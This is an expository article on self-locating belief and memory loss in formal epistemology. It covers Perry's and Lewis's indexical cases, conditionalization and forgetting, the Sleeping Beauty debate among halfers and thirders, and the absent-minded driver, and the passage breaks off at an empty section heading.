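# Memory erasure and memory tampering as thought experiments about self-locating belief

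## Self-locating belief and the part memory plays in it

A self-locating belief is a belief about who one is, where one is or what time it is, rather than about what the world as a whole is like. "I am on a mountain" and "it is Tuesday" are self-locating beliefs, while "water boils at a lower temperature on mountains" is a belief about the world. Most people hold self-locating beliefs without effort because they remember boarding the train or going to bed the night before. Philosophers and decision theorists have devised thought experiments in which memory no longer provides that support. Someone wakes with a memory missing or replaced by a false one, or learns that another person has exactly her memories, and must decide what to believe and do. These cases are hard because the standard rule for changing one's beliefs suits a reasoner who only ever gains information.

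### The shopper and the amnesiac

The usual starting point is a story from the philosopher John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), which involves no memory loss. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, but Perry never caught up. Then he realised that he was the shopper, so he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart.

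Perry must have come to believe something new, since he changed what he was doing, but it is hard to state the new belief without the word "I". It can't be that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, because he had believed that from the start. "John Perry is making a mess" won't do either, because that belief explains his stopping only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again uses "I". As Perry remarks, if he had believed he was Charles de Gaulle, "de Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained it just as well. The same problem arises with beliefs about time. A professor knows all morning that the department meeting starts at noon, but he sits motionless in his office until noon, when he gets up because he has come to believe that it starts *now*.

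Another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, is an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. He reads a detailed account of the library and even a biography of himself, but still does not know who or where he is. David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, explained that each book rules out some of the ways the world might be, but does not by itself settle which person in the world is holding it. Lingens can work out who and where he is if he learns that exactly one person anywhere is in the perceptual situation he is now in, and that this person is Lingens, on floor six, but for that he needs his own experience as well as the books.

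That solution works only if nobody else shares the situation. Lewis imagined two gods, one who lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and one who lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every fact about their world but doesn't know which of the two gods he is.

To describe what the gods lack, Lewis changed the objects of belief. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and on the older view, to believe something is to place oneself in a particular set of possible worlds. A centred world is a possible world with a position marked in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives the usual form, a triple of world, time and individual, $\langle w, t, i \rangle$. Each god knows $w$ but cannot tell which $i$ is his. Lewis also describes an insomniac who knows $w$, $i$ and even the date, but at 3:49 a.m.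 does not know $t$. Beliefs about the world fit the scheme too, as sets of triples in which only $w$ makes a difference, so Lewis called *all* belief self-locating. Later writers mostly keep the term for beliefs in which the time or the individual matters, and this section adopts that narrower use for convenience.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that the shopper shows anything special. They retell the story with Superman and Clark Kent: someone who keeps passing Superman while hunting for the messy Clark Kent has the same trouble, though the case doesn't involve "I". On their view these are ordinary cases of one thing under two names, and the shopper differs from a bystander only in that he can reach the sack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a belief about oneself may well be a belief about an object under a certain guise and still be a distinct kind of belief, since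 neither describing nor pointing supplies that guise. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still holds that there are some, at least in the sense he meant in 1979. The dispute matters little for cases about memory. Whichever theory of belief one prefers, the encyclopedia reports a general consensus that the usual rules of belief change need amending or supplementing to handle beliefs about "now" and "I".

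### Credence and the rule for changing it

Those rules apply to credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The standard rule for revising them is conditionalization, which sets the new credence in a hypothesis $H$ equal to the old credence in $H$ conditional on $E$, what one has learned since.

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P_{\text{old}}(H \mid E) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(H \text{ and } E)}{P_{\text{old}}(E)}$$

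Michael Titelbaum's *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (2008) gives a small example. Marilynn knows that someone has thrown a fair die, so her credence that it came up 3 is 1/6. A loudspeaker then announces that the number was odd. Her old credence in "3 and odd" was 1/6, since 3 is odd, and her old credence in "odd" was 1/2. Dividing the first by the second gives her new credence in 3, which is 1/3.

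Reflection, a companion principle that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, is the principle that present credence should match the credence one expects to have later. In symbols, $P_{\text{now}}(H \mid P_{\text{later}}(H) = x) = x$. If Marilynn is not sure what her later credence will be, her present credence should be the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Before the announcement, she expects her credence to become 1/3 if the speaker says "odd" and 0 if the speaker says "even", each with probability 1/2. The average is 1/6, which is her present credence. Someone who expects to learn things and to conditionalize on them will satisfy Reflection automatically.

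### What forgetting does to the rule

Suppose a person knows that a fair coin is about to land and has credence 0.5 in heads. She sees it land heads and raises her credence to 1, but later forgets how it landed. Most people would say she should go back to something like 0.5, because it would be strange for her to stay certain of heads while having no idea why. The example comes from the philosopher Christopher Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*.

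Someone who updates by conditionalization can never lose certainty in a claim $H$. If $P_{\text{old}}(H) = 1$, the possibilities in which $H$ is false have a total probability of 0. For any $E$ she then learns, provided she gave it some credence beforehand, all of $E$'s probability lies where $H$ is true, so $P_{\text{old}}(H \mid E) = 1$. Meacham points out that how the rule goes wrong depends on what counts as evidence. If a person's evidence is the strongest claim she is certain of, she breaks the rule by losing evidence. If her evidence is instead whatever her present experiences and memories leave open, she may lose evidence blamelessly, but the rule requires her to keep the credences she had before she lost it.

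Reflection also fails when people forget. Suppose the same person, still certain of heads, knows that by evening she will have forgotten the result and will have credence 0.5 in heads. Under Reflection, she should lower her credence to 0.5 now, even though she can see the coin lying heads up.

Defenders of conditionalization have two replies. The first is that the rule describes an ideal reasoner, who does not forget. This is coherent, but it does little to help a person whose memory someone else has removed, who has made no mistake in reasoning and still wants to know what to think. The second reply, which Meacham made in earlier work and Wolfgang Schwarz made without relying on the idealization, is a bigger problem for critics. The feeling that she should return to 0.5 seems to come from the thought that her credence should fit what is available to her now. Taking that thought seriously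 means giving up rules that tie today's credences to yesterday's, including conditionalization, and moving partway towards the view that rationality concerns single moments. So critics can't use the feeling to argue for a slightly better rule of the same type.

Even someone with a perfect memory has to give up some certainties as time passes. At 9:00 a person looks at a clock she knows to be accurate and is certain that it is 9:00. A minute later she should be certain that it is 9:01, so her credence that it is 9:00 should have dropped from 1 to 0, though she may have learned nothing about the world in between. Titelbaum describes someone at home in the dark with the phone unplugged, watching a film she knows by heart. She could have predicted every experience she is going to have and learns only that time has passed, yet "the opening scene is playing now" goes from true to false. The passing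 of time is also a problem for Reflection. At 11:30 Perry's professor can foresee that in half an hour he will be certain of "it is now noon", but he should not be certain of it already.

In these cases the reasoner still has her evidence but the truth of the claim has changed, whereas in the forgotten coin case she has lost evidence about a claim whose truth stayed the same. One might hope to treat the two problems separately, and Titelbaum has a neat way of dealing with the clock cases. Olga wakes and sees her bedside clock blinking 6 a.m., so she knows it reset during the night, though she is sure it is no more than a few hours off. She goes back to sleep, wakes again, and the clock blinks 2 p.m. Conditionalization can't settle how confident she should be that it is now afternoon, because at the first waking she had credence 0 in "the clock now reads 2 p.m.", and one can't divide by zero.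 Titelbaum replaces "now" with a description whose reference does not shift. At the first waking Olga can ask how likely it is that her *second* waking falls in the afternoon, supposing that the clock then reads 2 p.m. When she wakes the second time and sees 2 p.m., that probability is her credence that it is afternoon.

The repair for the moving "now" works because, when Olga wakes again, she remembers her first waking and so is certain that this is her second. Without that memory, she has no description that she can be sure picks out the present moment, and the repair fails. This is why erased memories cause much more trouble for self-locating belief than for belief about coins.

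### Updating from a fixed prior

A different rule, with versions in the literature going back to the 1950s, starts again from the beginning every time. Take one fixed starting credence function $P$, the prior. At each time $t$, let $E_t$ be the total evidence held at that time. Then

$$P_t(H) = P(H \mid E_t)$$

Meacham calls this ur-prior conditionalization, though prior-based updating is a plainer name. The formula doesn't use the reasoner's earlier beliefs. In the morning the coin-watcher's evidence is that a fair coin will land at noon, and the prior gives heads 0.5. At noon her evidence includes seeing the coin land heads, so her credence in heads is 1. In the evening her evidence is that a fair coin landed at noon and that she can't recall how. If the forgetting had nothing to do with the result, the prior gives heads 0.5 again, even though she was certain of heads at noon.

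The proviso about the forgetting is needed because the absence of a memory can itself be evidence. Suppose she knows that an experimenter would certainly erase her memory after heads, but would erase it only with probability 1/2 after tails. She then finds a gap in her memory. The prior probability of heads and a gap is 1/2, and that of tails and a gap is 1/4, so her credence in heads should be 2/3. The formula accounts for this without any special clause.

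If a reasoner forgets nothing and considers only claims whose truth does not change over time, her evidence only grows, and the two rules agree. Marilynn gets 1/3 under either rule. Prior-based updating can also handle the clock, as long as the prior does not assign probability 1 to a particular time. At 9:01, $E_t$ includes a clock reading of 9:01, and conditioning the prior on that reading yields the conclusion that it is 9:01.

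Much then depends on what the prior is. The credence function the reasoner started life with doesn't quite work. Meacham considers a robot that an engineer switches on with some fact already in its memory banks, so that its first credence in that fact is 1. If someone later deletes the memory banks, conditioning the robot's first credences on what is left still gives 1. Another option is to require only that *some* function exist which yields the reasoner's credences at every moment when conditioned on her evidence at that moment. That handles the deleted memory, but it gives no guidance to a person who has once made a mistake, because no function will then fit her whole history. Meacham leans towards treating the prior as the reasoner's standards for judging evidence, corrected where they are irrational. These standards are part of her present mental state and may change over time. He concedes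 that the proposal is incomplete, since it needs a measure of which rational function lies closest to a given person's standards, and nobody has supplied one.

The other term to specify in the formula is $E_t$, the total evidence held at $t$. Philosophers disagree about what it includes, and in particular about whether a past experience still counts when no true memory of it survives.

### Four ways to interfere with a memory

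The thought experiments involve four different operations on memory, and an answer that works for one may not work for another. For each operation, it helps to ask which centred worlds the agent can still rule out afterwards.

Erasure removes a memory without replacing it, as with the forgotten coin. The agent can then rule out fewer centred worlds, but the true one is still among those she considers possible. She may also notice that a memory is missing and reason from that.

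In a replacement, someone removes a true memory and inserts a false one that seems genuine. The coin-watcher saw heads but now seems to remember tails. She has no gap to notice, because her state of mind is the same as that of a person who saw tails. If she trusts the memory, she rules out the truth. If she knows that such tampering happens, she has to somewhat doubt even her genuine memories, because a false one would feel the same.

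Copying leaves the original agent's memory intact but creates a duplicate with the same memories and the same present experience, so those memories now fit two individuals. Lingens could hope to find that only one person in the world was in his perceptual situation, but an agent with a duplicate knows that two people are in hers. Like Lewis's gods, she could in principle know everything about her world without knowing which of its inhabitants she is. She can't use her memories to tell the two apart, because both have them.

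The last operation erases the old agent's memory completely and starts a new agent, with an empty memory, in an environment its predecessor has already changed. Here $E_t$ contains nothing about the past except what the agent can infer from its surroundings, so its beliefs about the past depend almost entirely on its prior. If that prior gives credence 0 to anyone having acted there before, no trace the predecessor left, however plain, can raise that credence.

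## Sleeping Beauty and the erased awakening

On Sunday evening, researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep until the experiment ends on Wednesday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it, so a Tuesday waking feels just like a Monday one. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads? Most philosophers say either 1/2 or 1/3, and are called halfers and thirders respectively.

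The philosopher Arnold Zuboff devised the first puzzles of this kind in the mid-1980s but didn't publish them at the time. In his experiments, which ran for a large number of days, a coin toss determined whether the subject was woken every day or only once, on a random day. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein used a version as Example 5 of a paper on imperfect recall, the branch of decision theory about agents who forget what they knew or did earlier. They gave reasons for both answers and didn't choose between them. Robert Stalnaker named the puzzle, and it became famous through Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), which argued for 1/3.

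Elga specifies that the drug resets Beauty's beliefs to what they were just before she fell asleep on Sunday. Without the drug there would be no puzzle, because she could tell what day it was by whether she remembered an earlier waking. If she didn't, she would know that it was Monday, and her credence in heads would stay at 1/2. If she did, she would know that it was Tuesday and that the coin had landed tails. Olga, with her blinking bedside clock, could think of the present as "my second waking" and reason from there, but Beauty has no description that she can be sure picks out the present waking. Elga points out that the drug doesn't have to be real, as long as Beauty believes it is.

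### Elga's argument for 1/3

A quick argument for 1/3 relies on counting. If the researchers run the experiment 100 times, they will wake Beauty about 50 times after heads and about 100 times after tails, so heads is the correct answer at a third of the wakings. A halfer can reply that heads is the correct answer in half of the *experiments*. Counting doesn't settle whether to count wakings or experiments, and Elga's main argument doesn't rely on it.

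When Beauty wakes, she could be in any of three situations: heads and Monday ($H_1$), tails and Monday ($T_1$), or tails and Tuesday ($T_2$). Elga first supposes that someone tells her the coin landed tails, which leaves $T_1$ and $T_2$. These feel exactly alike and belong to the same possible world, so no fact about the world could favour one over the other, and she should give them equal credence. Since learning "tails" only rules out $H_1$, the two credences must have been equal beforehand, so $P(T_1) = P(T_2)$.

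Next he supposes that someone tells her it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever happens, so they might as well toss the coin on Monday night, and her credence shouldn't depend on which schedule they follow. On the later schedule, Beauty is now thinking about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Her credence in heads should be 1/2, which means $P(H_1) = P(T_1)$. All three situations are then equally probable:

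$$P(H_1) = P(T_1) = P(T_2) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

On Elga's view, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday, 1/3 when she wakes, and 1/2 again if she learns that it is Monday.

### Lewis's argument for 1/2

David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001. He agreed that $T_1$ and $T_2$ are equally probable but thought the argument should start from Beauty's credence in heads on Sunday, which is 1/2. Only new evidence that bears on the coin should change that credence, and she gets none when she wakes, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once. Her credence in heads should therefore still be 1/2, and her credence in each of the two tails situations should be 1/4.

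Lewis then had to say what happens when Beauty hears that it is Monday. This rules out $T_2$, and conditionalizing gives

$$P(H_1 \mid \text{Monday}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A credence of 2/3 in heads is strange for a fair coin that may not have been tossed yet. It appears to conflict with Lewis's own Principal Principle, under which people should match their credence in an event to its known chance unless they have evidence about the outcome that bypasses the chance. Lewis accepted the 2/3 and argued that "it is Monday" is such evidence, since it gives Beauty information about the future that the coin will decide, namely that she is not in it now.

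Elga thinks Beauty's credence in heads must be 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, and infers that it was 1/3 before. Lewis thinks it must be 1/2 before she learns this, and infers that it rises to 2/3 afterwards. Her credence can't be 1/2 at both moments if she updates by conditionalizing when she learns the day.

Switching to prior-based updating doesn't settle the disagreement either. A prior that weights $H_1$, $T_1$ and $T_2$ in the ratio 1:1:1 gives Elga's answer, and one that weights them 2:1:1 gives Lewis's. The rule handles the drug well, but it doesn't determine which prior Beauty should have.

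### The dreamer who pinches herself

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius gave an argument for 1/3 that challenges Lewis's claim that Beauty has no relevant evidence. Suppose Beauty is a vivid dreamer. If the coin lands heads and the researchers let her sleep through Tuesday, she will dream then that she is waking up in the experiment. The dream will feel real unless she pinches herself, because pinches don't hurt in her dreams.

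When this Beauty seems to wake, she has four situations to consider: the three from the original case, and one in which the coin landed heads, it is Tuesday and she is dreaming. The coin is fair and she now seems to wake on both days whichever way it lands, so it seems right to give each situation 1/4. She then pinches herself and it hurts, which rules out the dream. The other three situations remain equally probable, so her credence in heads is 1/3. It would be odd if the original Beauty, who never dreams, should have a different credence from someone who has just established that she isn't dreaming.

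Lewis would find this hard to resist. His reasoning about the dreamer also starts with 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails, each divided equally between the days, and conditionalizing on the painful pinch takes him to 1/3 for heads as well. He would have to hold that the two women really do differ, perhaps because the dreamer has learned something she might not have learned, whereas the woman who doesn't dream was always going to find herself awake. That is consistent, but it makes Beauty's credence depend on whether she would have dreamed on a day when she is in fact asleep. The argument is weaker where it treats a dream as a situation Beauty might be in, with the same weight as a waking. A halfer who thinks that people don't really assess evidence in dreams may not agree to give each of the four possibilities a probability of 1/4.

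### Keeping the world and one's place in it apart

Another way to answer 1/2 is to deny that the pinch gives Beauty any evidence about the coin. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, proposed a rule with this effect, which he calls compartmentalized conditionalization. Like prior-based updating, it starts from a fixed prior over centred worlds and eliminates every centred world that the present evidence excludes. But the agent next divides credence among the possible worlds that have at least one position left, in proportion to those worlds' original priors, regardless of how many positions each has lost. The agent then divides each world's share among its remaining positions.

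On Sunday Beauty assigns 1/2 to heads worlds and 1/2 to tails worlds. Waking rules out no worlds, so her credences don't change. Learning that it is Monday rules out the Tuesday position in each tails world but not the Monday one, so every world remains possible and heads stays at 1/2. The same goes for the dreamer, whose pinch rules out a position in the heads worlds but not the worlds themselves. Meacham's rule thus gives 1/2 at both moments, which neither Elga nor Lewis could do, but learning the day no longer works by ordinary conditionalization. For Meacham, the table assumes equal priors for the two tails days.

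| | Heads, on Sunday | Heads and Monday, on waking | Tails and Monday, on waking | Tails and Tuesday, on waking | Heads, after hearing that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Meacham | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Meacham argues for the rule using the woman whose accurate clock changes from 9:00 to 9:01. Suppose she gives worlds A and B equal credence at 9:00. By 9:01, she has ruled out every centred world she considered possible a minute ago, and new ones have replaced them. If her prior simply covers centred worlds, nothing stops it from favouring A at 9:01 after treating the two equally at 9:00. She would then change her mind about the world just because a minute had passed. Elga and Lewis both need an extra principle linking the old centred worlds to the new ones to prevent this. On Meacham's rule,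 her credence in each world depends on the prior for the whole world, so it doesn't change until she learns something about the world.

Meacham also objects that the other two answers become hard to believe as the number of positions grows. His examples involve brains in vats, but a longer experiment like Zuboff's illustrates the same problem. Suppose that tails leads to a million wakings and heads to one, on the first day. Elga's reasoning implies that Beauty should wake with a credence in heads of 1/1,000,001, though the coin is fair and she knew she would wake. Lewis's reasoning implies that she should wake with a credence of 1/2, but that it should jump to 1,000,000/1,000,001 if she hears that it is the first day, possibly before anyone has tossed the coin. Meacham's rule gives 1/2 both when she wakes and after she hears what day it is.

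The rule has trouble, however, when the rooms Beauty might wake in look different. In a variation that Meacham himself raises, the researchers use a black room and a white room. After tails, Beauty wakes in the black room on Monday and the white room on Tuesday. After heads, a second coin decides which room she wakes in. Before she opens her eyes, her credence in heads is 1/2. If she then sees black walls, she can rule out half of the heads worlds, the ones where she wakes in the white room, but none of the tails worlds, since each of them includes a waking in the black room. The ratio of heads to tails is now 1/4 to 1/2, so her credence in heads drops to 1/3. White walls would have the same effect. She can therefore be sure, before she opens her eyes, that opening them will lower her credence in heads.

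Vincent Conitzer (2016) considers this kind of result fatal to what he calls the Halfer Rule, under which people revise their beliefs about the world using only their evidence about the world. In his example, Beauty wakes on both days regardless. The researchers toss two fair coins and show her the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday, without telling her which one she is looking at. Before she looks, she thinks the probability that the coins match is 1/2. If she sees heads, she learns about the world only that at least one coin landed heads. That leaves three equally probable combinations, and the coins match in one of them, so the rule gives 1/3. It also gives 1/3 if she sees tails. She therefore knows before looking that the rule will lower her probability to 1/3 whichever side she sees. This violates Reflection, even though she forgets nothing in the few seconds between the two judgments.

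Nor does the problem need special rooms or coins. Suppose that each waking comes with one of $k$ equally likely details, such as where a fly has settled on the ceiling, and that the details on different days are independent. A given detail is nearly twice as likely to turn up at some point in a two-waking experiment as in a one-waking experiment. On Meacham's rule, Beauty's credence in heads once she has noticed the detail is

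$$\frac{1/k}{1/k + 1 - (1 - 1/k)^2} = \frac{1}{3 - 1/k}$$

The rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 if there is only one possible detail and about 0.345 if there are ten, and the probability approaches 1/3 as the number grows. Any real bedroom has many possible details, so the rule would give almost the thirder's answer.

Meacham replies that such results affect only people who face a peculiar range of possibilities, whereas Elga's reasoning would push people like us towards believing that the world is full of our duplicates. He may be right that the second problem is worse in ordinary life. But Beauty does face a peculiar range of possibilities, and a rule that gives 1/2 only if she notices nothing about her room is weak support for that answer.

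### What changes on Monday

If Beauty's credence in heads falls to 1/3 on Monday, it does so although she has learned nothing that rules out any way the world might be. She could have known on Sunday exactly what the Monday waking would feel like. She has also forgotten nothing, because the researchers give her the drug only after that waking. Elga therefore presented the case as a new kind of counterexample to Reflection. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2, even though she knows it will be 1/3 the next morning through no fault in her reasoning or memory.

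Elga's explanation is that on Monday she no longer knows what day it is, and that the day has become relevant to the coin. Her credence in heads is an average over the two days:

$$P(\text{heads}) = P(\text{Mon})\,P(\text{heads} \mid \text{Mon}) + P(\text{Tue})\,P(\text{heads} \mid \text{Tue})$$

With his numbers this is $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} \times 0 = \frac{1}{3}$. Lewis can use the same equation with different numbers, $\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{4} \times 0 = \frac{1}{2}$. So they agree that Beauty has lost track of the day but disagree about the value of $P(\text{heads} \mid \text{Mon})$.

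Varying the drug's reliability helps show what the erasure contributes. Suppose Beauty knows that the drug works with probability $d$, and she wakes with no memory of an earlier waking. Elga's argument, adapted to this case, gives heads a credence of $1/(2+d)$, which falls from 1/2 if the drug never works to 2/5 if it works half the time and 1/3 if it always works. On Lewis's reasoning, her credence on waking is 1/2 whatever the value of $d$, but her credence after learning that it is Monday rises from 1/2 at $d=0$ to 2/3 at $d=1$. On Monday, the drug has not yet affected her. So on both accounts, the possibility that she has forgotten a waking affects her credence even when she has forgotten nothing. She would reason the same way if the researchers were lying and had only sugar pills.

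Beauty's puzzle involves more than losing track of time, because a tails world contains two moments that she can't tell apart, and the drug makes the second indistinguishable from the first. Wolfgang Schwarz says in *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time* that the diagnosis of just losing track of time is much more popular than his own. But people can lose track of time without getting into Beauty's difficulty. Suppose that the researchers use no drug and wake her only once, on Monday after heads and on Tuesday after tails. She won't know what day it is, but nobody would want her to move from 1/2. Meacham makes a similar point about a man who last saw a clock at 6:00 and can't tell whether it is now 7:00 or 7:05. The two times belong to different possible worlds, since an hour has passed since he looked in one and 65 minutes have passed in the other. His uncertainty about the time is therefore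 uncertainty about what has happened.

Schwarz prefers to compare Beauty to someone who splits in two. In his blog posts on self-location, he proposes that one's new credence in a claim should equal one's earlier credence that the claim *would* be true when the next information arrived, given what that information turned out to be. If Beauty applied this rule on Monday without worrying about the drug, she would be certain that it was Monday. But after tails the drug returns her to her Sunday state of belief, so on Tuesday she would apply the same rule and be certain, wrongly, that it was Monday. Her Sunday state in effect has two successors, and any change of belief she makes on the way to the first she will also make on the way to the second. Schwarz says that every account of such splitting he knows of leads to 1/2. The split adds a second day that it could be if the coin landed tails,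 but it doesn't make tails more probable.

Schwarz therefore thinks the choice between 1/2 and 1/3 depends on whether rationality ties today's credences to yesterday's. If it does, he finds 1/2 the most plausible answer. If it requires only that credences fit present evidence, the answer is 1/3. What to say about the forgotten coin depended on the same question. In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (2025), Schwarz adds that after tails Beauty can't meet the ideal standard, because she is bound to lose whatever she learned on Monday. She needs a fallback rule that allows for the loss, and he looks for it in the considerations that support the ideal standard.

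His approach must also account for Wednesday, when the experiment is over and Beauty knows what day it is. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz says it is surprisingly hard to determine how confident she should then be of heads. The intuitive answer is 1/2, so a thirder has to explain why her credence falls on Monday and later recovers. Prior-based updating offers a simple explanation. On Wednesday each world again contains just one moment that fits her evidence, so if the prior gives those two moments equal weight, her credence in heads is 1/2. Deriving Wednesday's credence from Tuesday's is harder, because if the coin landed heads, she was never awake on Tuesday.

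Wolfgang Spohn's *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* treats the puzzle as a mixture of uncertainty about the time, forgetfulness, and auto-epistemology, which is reasoning about one's own states of belief at other times. The separation is useful because on Monday morning Beauty has forgotten nothing but has to allow for having forgotten something, so forgetfulness enters only through auto-epistemology. Spohn responds to the trouble with Reflection by generalizing the principle so that it covers claims about "now" and no longer needs the usual informal exemptions, such as the one for people who will have forgotten things. Those who prefer to keep the exemptions could widen them to include anyone who will be *unsure* whether she has forgotten something. That would protect Reflection from Elga's example, but the principle would no longer apply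 to Beauty's Monday.

### Betting on the coin

One way to try to settle the matter is with bets, since a person's credence ought to show in the odds she accepts. Suppose that at each awakening someone offers to sell Beauty a ticket that pays £6 if the coin landed heads. She can't tell the awakenings apart, so assume she makes the same choice each time. The most she should pay depends on whether the bookmaker settles one ticket per awakening or only one per toss, ignoring any second ticket.

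| Bets settled | Price of ticket | Result if heads | Result if tails | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per toss | £3 | +£3 | −£3 | £0 |
| Once per toss | £2 | +£4 | −£2 | +£1 |
| Once per awakening | £3 | +£3 | −£6 | −£1.50 |
| Once per awakening | £2 | +£4 | −£4 | £0 |

The fair price is half the prize in the first arrangement and a third of it in the second. Thirders can point out that credence on waking should guide a decision made on waking, which favours the second arrangement. Halfers can answer that this arrangement doubles the stake exactly when Beauty is going to lose. Even someone certain that a coin was fair would refuse an even-odds bet on heads if the stake doubled on tails. The same choice between arrangements arises when measuring accuracy. If the penalty for a credence is the square of its distance from the truth, a credence of 1/3 gives the lowest expected total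 when every waking counts separately, and a credence of 1/2 does so when each experiment counts once.

Some thirders have hoped to make a stronger case with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. On Sunday a halfer takes an even bet of £15 on tails. At each waking she takes an even bet of £10 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses £15 and wins £10. If it lands tails, she wins £15 and loses £10 twice. Either way she loses £5. But Joseph Halpern constructed a Dutch book against thirders as well, as Schwarz notes in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. Some philosophers conclude that credences and betting odds can differ in such cases. Schwarz disagrees, but he denies that the sure loss shows Beauty to be irrational, at least if she is a halfer.

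The odds Beauty accepts are a poor guide to her credence. She may count only the ticket in front of her, or she may reason that if the coin landed tails she will buy, or has already bought, another. Suppose a ticket costs $c$ and pays £6 on heads, and the bookmaker settles every ticket. A halfer who counts both tickets breaks even when $\frac{1}{2}(6 - c) = \frac{1}{2}(2c)$, so she will pay up to £2. A thirder who counts only the present ticket breaks even when $\frac{1}{3}(6 - c) = \frac{2}{3}c$, so she too will pay up to £2. If the thirder counts both tickets, her limit is £1.20, and she turns down tickets that would make money on average. An observer who sees Beauty pay £2 therefore can't tell which credence she has without knowing how she thinks her present choice bears on the one she can't remember. Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver must also work out how his present choice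 bears on one he can't remember, though his problem involves no coin.

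## The absent-minded driver and the forgotten choice

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he can't turn back and has to spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he comes to one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, argued that he can make the best possible plan in the bar and then seem to have good reason to abandon it on the road.

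Unlike Beauty, who forgets a waking that the researchers imposed on her, the driver forgets a choice of his own. The chance that he has already passed an exit therefore depends on how he tends to choose.

### The plan made in the bar

If the driver must settle on one definite action, he can't get home. Leaving at every exit gives him 0 and driving on at every exit gives him 1. He does better if he leaves the matter to chance each time. A policy is a rule that fixes an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each state of its memory. The driver's memory is in the same state at both exits, so his policy is a single number $p$, the probability that he drives on. He ends up in the disastrous area with probability $1-p$, at home with probability $p(1-p)$ and at the motel with probability $p^2$. The policy is therefore worth

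$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The slope of this curve is $4 - 6p$, which is zero at $p = 2/3$. So the best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3 at each exit, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

The driver benefits from randomizing only if he makes a fresh draw at each exit, because if he tossed one coin in the bar and followed it at both exits, he would get 0 or 1. Piccione and Rubinstein also repeat John Isbell's 1957 proof that fresh draws help only an agent who can return to the same state of memory within a single run. For any other agent, the payoff is linear in the probabilities at each decision, so some definite action is always at least as good as a random one. But the driver's payoff contains $p^2$, because he uses the same $p$ twice.

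### Second thoughts at the exit

The driver adopts $p = 2/3$, sets off and comes to an exit. In 300 such trips he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so it seems reasonable for him to have credence 3/5 that this is the first. He gets this figure by counting arrivals, as a thirder counts Beauty's wakings.

He then reconsiders $p$. If he is at the first exit, a policy of driving on with probability $p$ is worth $4p - 3p^2$, as before. If he is at the second, it is worth $4(1-p) + p$, or $4 - 3p$. Weighting these by his credences gives

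$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4 - 3p) = \tfrac{8}{5} + \tfrac{6}{5}p - \tfrac{9}{5}p^2$$

This is greatest at $p = 1/3$, where it equals 9/5, whereas his original plan gives 8/5. He appears to have a reason to change his mind, although he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed since. Yet a driver who always used 1/3 would average $V(1/3) = 1$, the same as he would get by driving straight to the motel every time.

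His revised choice is also unstable. If he switches to 1/3 whenever he reconsiders, he reaches the second exit on only a third of his trips, so his credence that this is the first should be 3/4. With that credence, the same calculation gives 1/2, which changes the credence again. Credence and choice agree at $p = 4/9$, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein call it the only time-consistent strategy, meaning the only one the driver would not want to revise in this way once on the road.

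The driver also values his original plan at 4/3 in the bar but at 8/5 when he reaches an exit, which is odd but harmless. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger who has no control over the car, which leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two identical intersections. His credence that the car will pass both is 1/4 at the start and 1/3 at an intersection, even though he was certain all along that he would reach one. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both loses $5 on average if he buys it at the start and gains about $3.33 on average if he buys it at an intersection.

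The passenger isn't making a mistake. If he buys a ticket at every intersection he comes to, he makes $5 a trip on average, because he always holds two tickets when the car goes all the way. Like Beauty's Monday, the case violates Reflection through no fault of the passenger. If the driver has made a mistake, it is probably in how he uses his credence to choose.

### One choice at a time

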